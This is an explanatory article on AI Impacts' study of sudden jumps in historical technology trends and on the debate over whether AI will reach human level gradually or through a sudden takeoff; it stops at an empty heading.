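# AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps in technology, and its use in forecasting AI takeoff

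## What AI Impacts measured and the ten large jumps it found

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop. Between 2015 and 2020 it searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, in which a quantity such as the length of the longest bridge span or the power of the strongest explosive advanced further at once than it would have in decades or centuries at its earlier pace. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were the main authors. AI Impacts published the project page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in February 2015. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) presented the main results case by case in April 2020.

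AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI will reach human level by a sudden jump or step by step. It thought a large jump to advanced AI would be more likely to shift power, take people by surprise and be dangerous. The answer also affects what research is worth doing. If jumps are likely, extending current trends to predict when AI will reach human level is less useful than working out how to prepare or how to get advance warning.

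Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as humans to AI far more capable, and it can be fast or slow, smooth or sudden. A base rate is how often something happens in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. A prior is the probability a forecaster starts from before weighing evidence specific to the case. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, while taking the inside view means reasoning from how the case itself works. AI Impacts was building an outside view of AI by finding out how often other technologies jump. The idea was to start from that rate and then adjust for whatever is special about AI.

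### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The team began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Sources included questions on Facebook and Quora, Google Images searches for abrupt graphs, and a bounty. Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* that the group was offering $50 to $500 for a good historical example and then knew of only two large ones, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. The team deliberately looked where jumps seemed likely, and by 2020 it had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas.

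Each suggestion needed a metric, meaning a quantity whose progress could be tracked, and there was usually more than one option. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several, including cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton, and the number of injured workers. The available data often determined which metric the team used. The team left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street or the number of live fish in Times Square.

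For every new record in a series, a researcher then decided what the trend had been up to that point. The default was a straight line or an exponential curve. If the series did not bend upwards the team usually called it linear, and in doubtful cases it leaned towards exponential. The past rate was simply the average between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, with no line of best fit. One jump was not enough to start a new, faster trend; two in a row were. The size of a jump on a linear trend is then

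jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the last value

For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. The score is ln(new value ÷ last value) divided by the average yearly rise in the logarithm, minus the years since the last value. A century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress at once therefore scores zero. A point with fewer than two earlier values gets no score, since there is no earlier trend to compare it with. This excludes metrics that start from zero, where the first item of a new kind would count as an infinite improvement.

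The George Washington Bridge, between New York and New Jersey, is an example of how AI Impacts calculated the size of a jump. Korzekwa (2020), *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the figures in metres. The longest suspension span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 in 1929, a gain of 388 metres in 103 years, or about 3.77 metres a year. The new bridge opened in 1931 with a span 503 metres longer than the record. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 134 years. It took two, so the bridge came about 132 years early. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports the same figure, calculated in feet.

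The result depends on using a straight line, since an exponential curve through the same records of 1826 and 1929 would put the George Washington Bridge only about 54 years ahead. AI Impacts concedes that the history of bridge spans doesn't closely fit either shape, and that the sizes of the jumps depend on the trend chosen. The bridge was one of five that remained at least ten years ahead under every straight line the team tried. It therefore seems fairly safe to call it a jump, but less safe to count it among the hundred-year jumps.

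AI Impacts called any jump of at least ten years a discontinuity, moderate if it was 10 to 100 years and large if it was at least 100. By size alone, Columbus's second voyage counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but the earlier trend was based on little more than Viking ships and his first voyage. AI Impacts attributed the jump to chance, a more experienced crew, and the fact that Columbus, unlike on his first voyage, was trying to reach the place where he landed. To separate out such cases, a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break from a well-established trend, and the team called those that were "robust".

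Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Five more, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced moderate, robust jumps. Another 48 made some metric jump by at least ten years' worth of progress, but the earlier data were too noisy, short or patchy for the jump to be remarkable. Much of the data came from Wikipedia, and the team did not check all of it. Grace would not have been surprised if closer work changed one or two entries on the list of ten, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

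### The ten events

| Event | Date | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size, by tonnage or displacement | 416 or 407 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
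| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers, and of military payloads, across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
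| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

(Grace's own quick list dates the missile to 1958, but the first successful test was in August 1957.)

The last column divides each jump by the past rate of progress, so a metric that has barely moved for millennia can produce an enormous number, and the column doesn't rank the jumps by importance. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, was far taller than the previous record of 13 metres, but its figure of 9,000 years comes mainly from how slowly the record had grown before it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead among the tallest structures ever built and 54 years ahead among the tallest standing at the time. The all-time record had hardly risen between 1311 and 1884, whereas the tallest buildings still standing had been getting taller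 as new towers replaced damaged ones.

The size of a jump also depends on how narrowly the metric is defined. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable needed about 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words. Ships took over a week, so the cable was a huge gain for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* says that its choice of a 140-character message was somewhat arbitrary, and that counting only transatlantic messages excludes the land telegraph and other technologies that might have been intermediate steps.

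### Where the jumps came from

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious example. AI Impacts compared explosives by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of weight of the explosive. Early gunpowder scores about 0.5, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 scored 1.85, less than a fourfold increase over eleven centuries. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, scored about 4,500. That jump represents roughly 7,000 years of progress on an exponential trend and 3.8 million years on a linear one, so the exact number means little. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports a jump of more than 3,000 years on each alternative trend tested.

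Grace lists several features of the bomb that could explain the jump. Fission was newly discovered physics, and it gave access to energy that chemical reactions cannot release. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. By the time scientists realized such a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a vast scale. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, but AI Impacts doubted that this threshold made the jump so large. A threshold can explain why there is no weak first version, but the factor of more than two thousand comes from the difference between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei.

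The available estimates don't suggest that nuclear explosives were cheaper than conventional ones in 1945. AI Impacts estimated, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and that the same energy from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. The nine bombs the United States had produced by 1946 cost about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent if the whole cost of the Manhattan Project is included. Counting only the cost of making one more bomb, the figure is about $16,800, but this is based on an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral before take-off that the bomb had cost about $25 million. These comparisons are rough because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb, and there is no long series of prices from which to draw a trend. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that cost may have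 improved smoothly because people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most, which makes progress on those measures smooth when there are plenty of small improvements to find. Buyers of explosives cared more about power per dollar than power per kilogram.

The jump in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, also came from new physics. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 K (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K, and a year later YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 K. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rose by 0.41 K a year before the jump and 5.7 K a year after it, so the jump was also the start of a faster trend.

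The jump in transatlantic speed in 1919 came from aeroplanes gaining enough range to cross the ocean, rather than from a surprise of this kind. Until then ships were the fastest way across, and the record for liners had slowly risen to 26 knots. The British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown, competing for a *Daily Mail* prize, crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, averaging 106 knots. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but until they could fly about 1,600 miles in one hop they had no transatlantic speed to record, so sixteen years of gains entered the series at once. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first plane could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record for liners in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been some six years ahead of the ships, which is too little to count as a jump.

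The intercontinental missile repeated the pattern more strongly, because a missile's range depends almost entirely on its speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the distance it covers at the best angle is its launch speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity. To cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, it must travel at about 7,000 knots. The fastest plane in the series before 1957 flew at 288. The Soviet R-7 travelled at something like 10,000 knots. AI Impacts was unsure of the exact speed, but the uncertainty hardly affects the result. In *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, AI Impacts calculates that the missile would have had to fly at less than 2,314 knots to be under a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend, and at that speed it would have come down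 within 300 kilometres.

The jump also depended on rockets improving faster than planes. If they had improved no faster, they would have reached intercontinental range later, when planes were already fast enough to close the gap in speed. Grace argues that someone watching both trends could have foreseen what would happen once rockets had the range. This seems right, and it means that a jump in one metric need not surprise someone who follows the underlying metrics.

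The *Great Eastern* is harder to interpret. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, and at its launch in 1858 it had about six times the volume of any other ship. AI Impacts had no long data series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. This substitute is reasonable because the biggest ship in the world three years earlier was only about 4% larger than the biggest warship. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in displacement, the weight of the ship.

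The warships, however, had not been growing exponentially. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* found that a hyperbola fits them better, a curve that steepens so fast that it runs off to infinity at a definite date. For tonnage the curve is

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants fitted to the data. One divided by the cube of the tonnage then falls in a straight line, and it reaches zero in about 1869. On this curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, depending on the measure of size. That is less modest than it sounds. With ships of any size whatever due by 1869, a ship launched in 1858 could not have been more than about 11 years early in tonnage.

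Neither curve is very reliable. Against the exponential, eleven of the navy's own ships count as jumps in tonnage, which suggests that it fits badly, and the hyperbola had to fail by 1869. A simpler check, which needs no curve and has the benefit of hindsight, is how long the rest of the world took to catch up. Nuño Sempere's independent study, *Discontinuous Progress*, found that matching the ship's length took about forty years. By that measure, the ship was a moderate jump.

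The Great Eastern had an innovative iron hull, but as far as Grace could tell, it existed mainly because Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its holds were never full, it lost money for years, and its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable, including the cable of 1866. The Paris Gun may be a similar case. The German army used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away, with shells that rose about 25 miles. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels, but its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Artillery makers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. One rich or stubborn customer can move the record for a metric like ship size or altitude a long way without any matching advance in what engineers know.

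### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Several inventions that people suggested as obvious examples did not make the list. The most surprising is penicillin. AI Impacts looked at syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses, and found no jump of even ten years in American cases or deaths. Deaths did fall steeply, but the fastest fall came slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. From a tentative reading of the medical literature, Grace found that penicillin was much less terrible to take than its predecessor, nicknamed the "magic bullet", but not much more effective in patients who actually took it. A measure that included the misery of treatment might show a larger jump, but no figures for one are readily available. Treatment had been improving quickly anyway, with the magic bullet itself arriving not long after mercury was the usual remedy.

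Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 came closer. AI Impacts estimated that it put the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend, a moderate jump, but the data were too thin to call it robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, but this more likely reflects missing records than real advances. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin and grew at the same pace afterward, and people kept using other ginning methods for at least sixty years.

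It is hard to tell whether the printing press caused a sudden jump, partly because the figures for books produced in western Europe come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years. With data that sparse, a point a century ahead of the curve is not unusual, and the jump around the time of the press was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. The price of books also fell sharply after the press, but it seems to have fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The change in growth is easier to see. Book production had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the press arrived it was doubling every 43 years.

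## How often large jumps happen

The base rate calculated from the ten events depends heavily on what they are divided by. AI Impacts gives several rates for its 38 trends, and each measures something different.

| Rate | What it measures | The same rate in trends with at least one large, robust jump |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | Share of trends with any jump of ten years or more, robust or not (20 of 38) | |
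| 32% | Share of trends with a large, robust jump (12 of 38) | |
| 14% | Share of a trend's total progress that came in large, robust jumps | 38% |
| 1.4% | Share of new data points in a trend that were large, robust jumps | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | Large, robust jumps per trend per year | 0.2% |

The ten events produced 14 large, robust jumps in 12 trends, because one event can move several metrics. Each trend counts once in the figures of 53% and 32%, although the record of structure heights covers more than ten thousand years and the record of chess programs only 34. Neither figure therefore gives the chance of a jump within a particular period.

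The yearly rate is an average of the rates in the individual trends, so a short trend has as much weight as a long one. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02% a year, but thousands of early years with poor data dominate that figure.

Large jumps happen in only 0.1% of years but account for 14% of progress, because each one adds many years' worth of progress at once. Suppose a metric rises by one unit a year for a thousand years and also jumps once, by 150 units. The jump happens in one year out of a thousand but accounts for 13% of the metric's total gain. Grace interprets the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrived in a large, robust jump, so it is arguably the most relevant figure for AI, where the worry is about one particular level.

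### Selection and missing data

AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The team searched for jumps, so it expects its set of cases to be "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. It wanted to learn roughly how easy these are to find and where they arise, and it had no formal procedure for picking cases.

Other features of the study make jumps look rarer than they are. The team often examined only part of a trend's history. For image recognition, it had two years of contest results to judge AlexNet against, the neural network that won in 2012. For seven trends, the team had so little data that it was mostly judging whether a single development stood out, and it found no jumps in any of them. Leaving those seven out raises the share of trends with a large, robust jump from 32% to 39%. The team also gave no score to a data point if it suspected earlier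 records were missing.

The team left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, podcast host Daniel Filan asked Grace in 2021 how many of these would turn out to be jumps. Grace guessed something like the proportion already found, ten events in 38 trends, but was unsure in which direction the remaining biases would shift it. Proving a jump is hard because it requires good data from just before the event. As far as Grace could recall, some of the suggestions had arrived when the team already had too many, and others were hard to find data for. History therefore probably contains more than ten large jumps. The unchecked cases provide little evidence about ordinary technologies, though, because people suggested them for the same reason as the rest.

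The 38 trends also overlap. They cover 21 areas, and four of the ten events come from three closely related metrics of speed across the Atlantic. The Pyramid of Djoser appears in several trends of structure height. Nine of the 21 areas (43%) contain at least one of the ten events.

Selection is probably the most serious of these problems. Dropping the trends with thin data changes the headline figure by seven percentage points, whereas choosing trends because they had large jumps could have inflated it several times over. Calling the figure an upper bound for a typical technology therefore seems fair, but the study can't show how far below it the true rate is.

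### Grace's revised view

The study nevertheless persuaded Grace that jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* had taken the earlier view that jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on natural and desirable metrics. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

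In the project's early years, the team received few promising suggestions, and many suggested jumps turned out not to be jumps. Grace took this as a sign that there weren't many to find. Later the team received better suggestions and came across many jumps where it hadn't been looking. Grace concluded that there had been many jumps to find all along and that deliberate searching was a poor way to find them.

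The team's more systematic method also found many jumps that don't look remarkable at a glance. These jumps were not robust, and Grace was less sure how much they matter. They affect the 53% figure but not the 32% figure. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Grace described large jumps as "not never" but not that common.

About two years after Grace's post, a reviewer on the discussion forum LessWrong reread it and was surprised to have misremembered the finding as "discontinuities barely happen at all", with nuclear weapons as a possible but questionable exception.

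### A less selected sample

Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether its progress had included a jump. He thought 19 had one, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not.

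He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the sample. They were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA. He guessed that a third of these, or four technologies, would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump. That is 8% of the sample, which he rounded to about 10%. He also suspected that the test was too strict, because it excluded the fall in book prices after the printing press.

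This sample is better for estimating a base rate, but the individual judgements are less reliable. AI Impacts calculated the size of each jump from data, while Sempere relied on his own impression and suspected that his interest in jumps would lead him to see too many. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, later reviewed the 12 and doubted several. For example, the transistor jump was based on the MOSFET, the type used in modern chips, but the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Shah classed aviation and PCR as cases of an ability going from nothing to something, a kind of jump that AI Impacts' method excludes.

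Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. Counting from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. That matches AI Impacts' figure, but the average includes technologies such as printing and aluminium, whose histories go back a thousand years or more. Leaving out printing and counting from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, cut the average wait to 88 years, or about 1% a year. This figure applies only to technologies that did jump, and multiplying it by a 10% chance that a technology jumps at all gives 0.1% a year again. The agreement with AI Impacts is less impressive than it looks because it relies on a guess that one in three big jumps would pass the stricter test.

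For AI, he raised the chance of a large, robust jump to 30%, at perhaps 2% a year if there is one. He said he had not done this in a principled way and might change his mind with more thought. He raised it partly because GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. A commenter objected that GPT-3 was close to a textbook case of continuous progress when measured in the usual way, by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had found that performance improved predictably with scale and had paid for a bigger model. Others replied that a sudden rise in spending can also cause a jump, as it had in several of AI Impacts' own cases.

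Another commenter, who had worked on the AI Impacts study, pointed out that some of the 50 categories, such as robotics, are very broad, while others, such as condoms, are narrow. A broad category contains many technologies, so it will probably include a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in each of them. The rate for a single technology could therefore be much lower than 24%. The commenter thought that AI might be best treated as a broad category, which would favour the 24% rate, but that many of the jumps might then not matter for safety. For example, a jump in diagnosing cancer is less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

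Sempere replied by sorting his sample into 21 broad categories and 29 narrower ones. Big jumps were equally common in both, at 24%, but there were only five cases in the broad group and seven in the narrower one, so the true rates could still differ considerably. Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad categories, at 29% against 10%, which somewhat supports the objection. He suggested that a broad field has more places for a jump to happen, but that each jump moves the whole field less.

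### Which trends jump

Most jumps in AI Impacts' data occurred in metrics it calls features, which measure something good that isn't the main point of the activity, such as the size of a ship. Other metrics measure the main point more closely, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, or overall value after costs. AI Impacts also separated products from technical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator.

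The 16 product features had 4.6 jumps each on average, and the other 22 metrics had 0.7. For jumps of at least a century's progress, the averages were 2 and 0.3. These counts include jumps that were not robust. Much of the gap comes from trends that jumped repeatedly, but product features were also more likely to jump at least once (13 of the 16, compared with 7 of the other 22).

One possible reason is that a feature can change a lot without much change in what engineers are able to do. Korzekwa drew this lesson from the history of building heights, which tracked the underlying technology very poorly. AI performance might also jump if it behaved the same way. Korzekwa doubted that it would, because the AI abilities people worry about are much more valuable than height in a building, but noted that penicillin was valuable too and still went unused for a decade.

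There is little evidence on jumps in performance itself. None of the six product performance metrics had a jump of a century or more, while 39% of all 38 trends had at least one, robust or not. If performance metrics were no different from the rest, all six would lack one about 5% of the time. But the count of zero apparently leaves out the two obscure cotton gins of the 1700s, which would be large jumps if the records are complete. Grace also warns that people may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of metric than in others, which would distort a set built from suggestions.

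Jumps were also closely linked to changes in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends the growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. Of the 18 trends without a jump, at most one had a sharp change in growth. In 1956, for example, the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year, and afterwards it rose by 129 each year. If the link is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress may follow. Grace thought the link was important but called it a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

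The way AI Impacts measured jumps may explain part of the link. The team kept using the old rate until it had seen two jumps in a row, so the first records of a faster trend can count as jumps even if progress is smooth. Suppose a metric speeds up from one unit a year to ten, and the next record comes two years later. The gain of 20 units would have taken 20 years at the old rate, 18 more than it took, so the record counts as an 18-year jump.

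This effect is too small to explain the largest jumps. When growth in the record temperature for superconductors sped up from 0.41 K to 5.7 K a year, the faster rate alone would have put a record set one year later about 13 years ahead of the old trend, but YBa2Cu3O7 was 140 years ahead.

### From past jumps to AI

A sudden takeoff requires a large jump around the point where AI reaches human level, not just at some time in the history of AI. In the interview with Filan, Grace said that a jump at a particular level of progress seems much less likely than a jump at some point. The calculations below use an arbitrary period of 20 years to illustrate how much the answer depends on the starting figure.

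| Starting figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: 0.1% a year | 1 − 0.999^20 | 2% |
| Sempere, any technology: 10% chance of a jump, at 1% a year if there is one | 0.10 × (1 − 0.99^20) | 2% |
| Sempere, AI: 30% chance of a jump, at 2% a year if there is one | 0.30 × (1 − 0.98^20) | 10% |
| AI Impacts: share of progress that came in large, robust jumps | used directly | 14% |

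The first three results give the chance of a large jump at any time in the 20 years. Even if AI reaches human level within that period, the jump could come well before or after, so the chance of a jump at that point is lower. The 14% refers to a particular level, but it comes from trends that people picked because they looked jumpy. Sempere's sample suggests that about 8% of technologies have a large, robust jump, a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%. Dividing the 14% by four as well would give 3.5%.

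On the other hand, a yearly rate based on centuries of data on ships and bridges could be too low for a field that moves as fast as AI. Another method is to count records instead of years. If AI set one important record a year and each had a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, the chance of at least one large jump in 20 years would be about 25%. That is probably much too high, because the records in AI Impacts' trends had more time to improve on the last than yearly AI records would. Dividing one of AI Impacts' averages by the other suggests that its records came very roughly 14 years apart.

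Shah thought 24% was a "pretty reasonable" estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history, but gave four reasons why the chance should be much lower for AI. Together, these would bring it well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that he was wrong.

The most straightforward reason is timing, since a 24% chance of a big jump over the whole history of a field is compatible with a 5% chance around human level. If a jump were equally likely in any of five equal stretches of progress, the chance of one in the stretch containing human level would be about 5%. Shah also pointed out that people have been working on AI for some sixty years and now put a lot of effort into it. They have probably already found most of the easy improvements, which leaves less room for a sudden one.

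Shah thought the main disagreement was about causes. Nobody could point to anything in AI that seemed likely to produce a jump, whereas the physics behind nuclear weapons and spaceflight arguably made those jumps predictable. Shah conceded that they might seem predictable only in hindsight. Accepted theory had seemed to rule out the superconductor of 1987, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

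The remaining reason is that the jump people fear in AI is far larger than the ones Sempere called big. Shah compared it to a history in which the first weapon able to destroy a city could also destroy the Earth. But AI is likely to matter more than most technologies, as Shah acknowledged, so a jump of ordinary size in some underlying trend could have much larger effects.

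## The argument from rare jumps to gradual AI progress

Shah's estimate for AI was low partly because nobody could point to anything in AI that seemed likely to produce a jump. AI Impacts had gone through the candidates in 2018, on its page about the likelihood of a jump around AGI. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced the collection as a way to get the arguments written down, since years of debate had changed few minds. The reasoning has four premises:

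1. Large jumps are rare on measures that people care about.
2. Without evidence specific to AI, a forecaster should give AI the same low chance of a jump as any other technology.
3. The reasons people have offered for treating AI as an exception are weak.
4. One party gaining decisive power over everyone else, or a single all-important deployment of AI, arguably requires a large jump.

If all four hold, AI will probably reach human level gradually, and plans that assume a sudden takeover matter less.

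In 2018 AI Impacts described the base rate of jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate as "extremely low". It had verified about five cases, including nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors and rocket cars. The 2020 study found jumps of that size in just over half its trends, so "extremely low" no longer fits, even allowing for how the trends were selected. The 2018 page also excluded measures that nobody is trying to do well on, which might have ruled out the Paris Gun's altitude record.

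The second premise assumes that past technologies are comparable to AI in the first place, which some critics deny.

### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

A count of past jumps doesn't explain why they should be rare. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered an explanation in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), published the same day as Grace's post. He argued that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as good, someone will build the worse version first. Very powerful AI should therefore arrive, and already be changing the world, before incredibly powerful AI does.

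Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes, output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Christiano called his scenario a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, nearly seven times today's rate.

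His argument has two conditions, and each failed in some of the ten historical cases. Few people were trying to build anything like the *Great Eastern*. Many people wanted to fly the Atlantic, but a plane with slightly too little range could not cross it, so the worse version was not nearly as good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, disputed the second condition in a published 2021 exchange with Christiano. He agreed that every breakthrough has precursors, but argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. For example, an almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but it produced no useful power. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in Go performance.

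AI Impacts had left a similar question open about AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that mastered several board games. AI Impacts said one substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure people had already worked to improve, would make it expect more jumps around AGI. AlphaGo seems a fair candidate, since people had been writing Go programs for decades.

The dispute therefore depends on whether a slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful as a better one. Most of the reasons for treating AI as an exception are reasons to think it would be much less useful.

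### From apes to humans

Humans are vastly more successful than other apes in some respects, yet little evolutionary time separates them. If a small change in brains caused this difference, a small change in software might cause a similar jump in AI capabilities. Similarly, if bigger brains explain the difference, running AI on more hardware could bring disproportionate gains.

AI Impacts replied that evolution favoured short-term physical and social success, not the things humans turned out to be good at. Early humans may not have been far ahead of other apes by that measure. Talking to Filan in 2021, Grace compared human evolution to spending decades on chess programs and then writing one for "shmess", a game much like chess. Shmess programs would go from nothing to very good at once, because most of the skill already existed and nobody had applied it to shmess. AI developers are aiming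 at usefulness from the start, so it should improve more steadily. The 2020 results fit this explanation, since most jumps occurred in features that were not the main point of the activity.

Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brains. Grace pointed out that an AI with good communication skills would then merely join the pool of knowledge that humans already share. AI Impacts thought that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they neared human level.

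Yudkowsky was unpersuaded. He argued that evolution made humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape, so a small change that brings very broad new abilities must exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. This seems right, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find such a change before they have built weaker systems that are already useful. Yudkowsky conceded that modern training methods lead somewhat more toward such systems than evolution did.

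AI Impacts said it might find the argument compelling if individual humans proved radically better than apes at something evolution was plausibly selecting for, or if individual ability explained human success better than shared knowledge does. It also wanted figures on how brain size relates to intelligence.

### One simple algorithm

Intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, in which case AI would improve enormously as soon as someone found it. Evolution seems to have found intelligence quickly, and some people think many other intellectual tasks mostly require the same mental moves as Go. Others suspect that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, already is the algorithm. If so, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which normally brings steady progress.

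AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. To change its mind, it wanted both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that it had overlooked. This reply depends on the base rate of jumps, so it weakened somewhat in 2020. One of the ten large jumps, the 1987 superconductor, was arguably a simple invention, a recipe for a ceramic.

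### Starting high and crossing thresholds

The first aeroplane was forty feet wide, and nobody had to work up to that width from much smaller flying machines. A new technology can start high on a measure that did not exist before, and AGI might do so on a measure that matters.

AI Impacts answered that anything so important would also cause a jump in some broader, older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. It would reconsider if someone found a counterexample, or if history showed that technologies that became valuable tended to start at a high level or cause jumps.

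The 2020 results support the logic of this answer but make it less reassuring. Aeroplanes, the first telegraph cable and the intercontinental missile all started high when they first crossed the Atlantic, and each caused a jump in an older measure, as AI Impacts said it should. But that means at least three of the ten large jumps came from technologies that started high.

Steady technical progress can also produce a sudden change in what a technology is good for. A boat that improves a little each year will one day be able to reach the next island. AI Impacts replied that if a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times as useful as one just under, makers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of guns may then jump, but value for money will not, because the better gun costs so much more. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern,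 since they did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts added that even if jumps in value turned out to be common, the argument would become only mildly stronger, because it applies no more to AI than to other technologies.

Value for money is the wrong measure for the fourth premise, though. If the worry is that one party could gain decisive power, a jump in what money can buy at any price is enough to justify it. An army that pays a hundred times as much for a gun that is a hundred times as useful gets no better value for money, but it may still win the war.

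One threshold specific to AI is human-level ability. Because humans run the world, going from slightly worse than people to slightly better could have very large effects. AI Impacts doubted that there is a single point where this happens, because people differ widely in skill and a machine will overtake them at different times on different tasks. It would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow on some ability that matters in almost every area.

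Filan listed AI Impacts' figures for how long AI took to get from beginner to top human level or beyond: 38 years in draughts, about 30 in chess and in Go, and 21 in the video game StarCraft. In image classification, it took only about three years. Grace suggested that people are naturally good at recognizing images and so differ less from one another, whereas skill at chess depends on how much effort they put in. The board games are decent evidence against a single threshold, but image classification shows that AI can cross the human range quickly on some tasks.

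Another objection is that a developer with one AGI could soon run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replied that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player spreads to millions of machines, but on each it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore make an existing jump matter more, but it doesn't create one.

### AI improving AI

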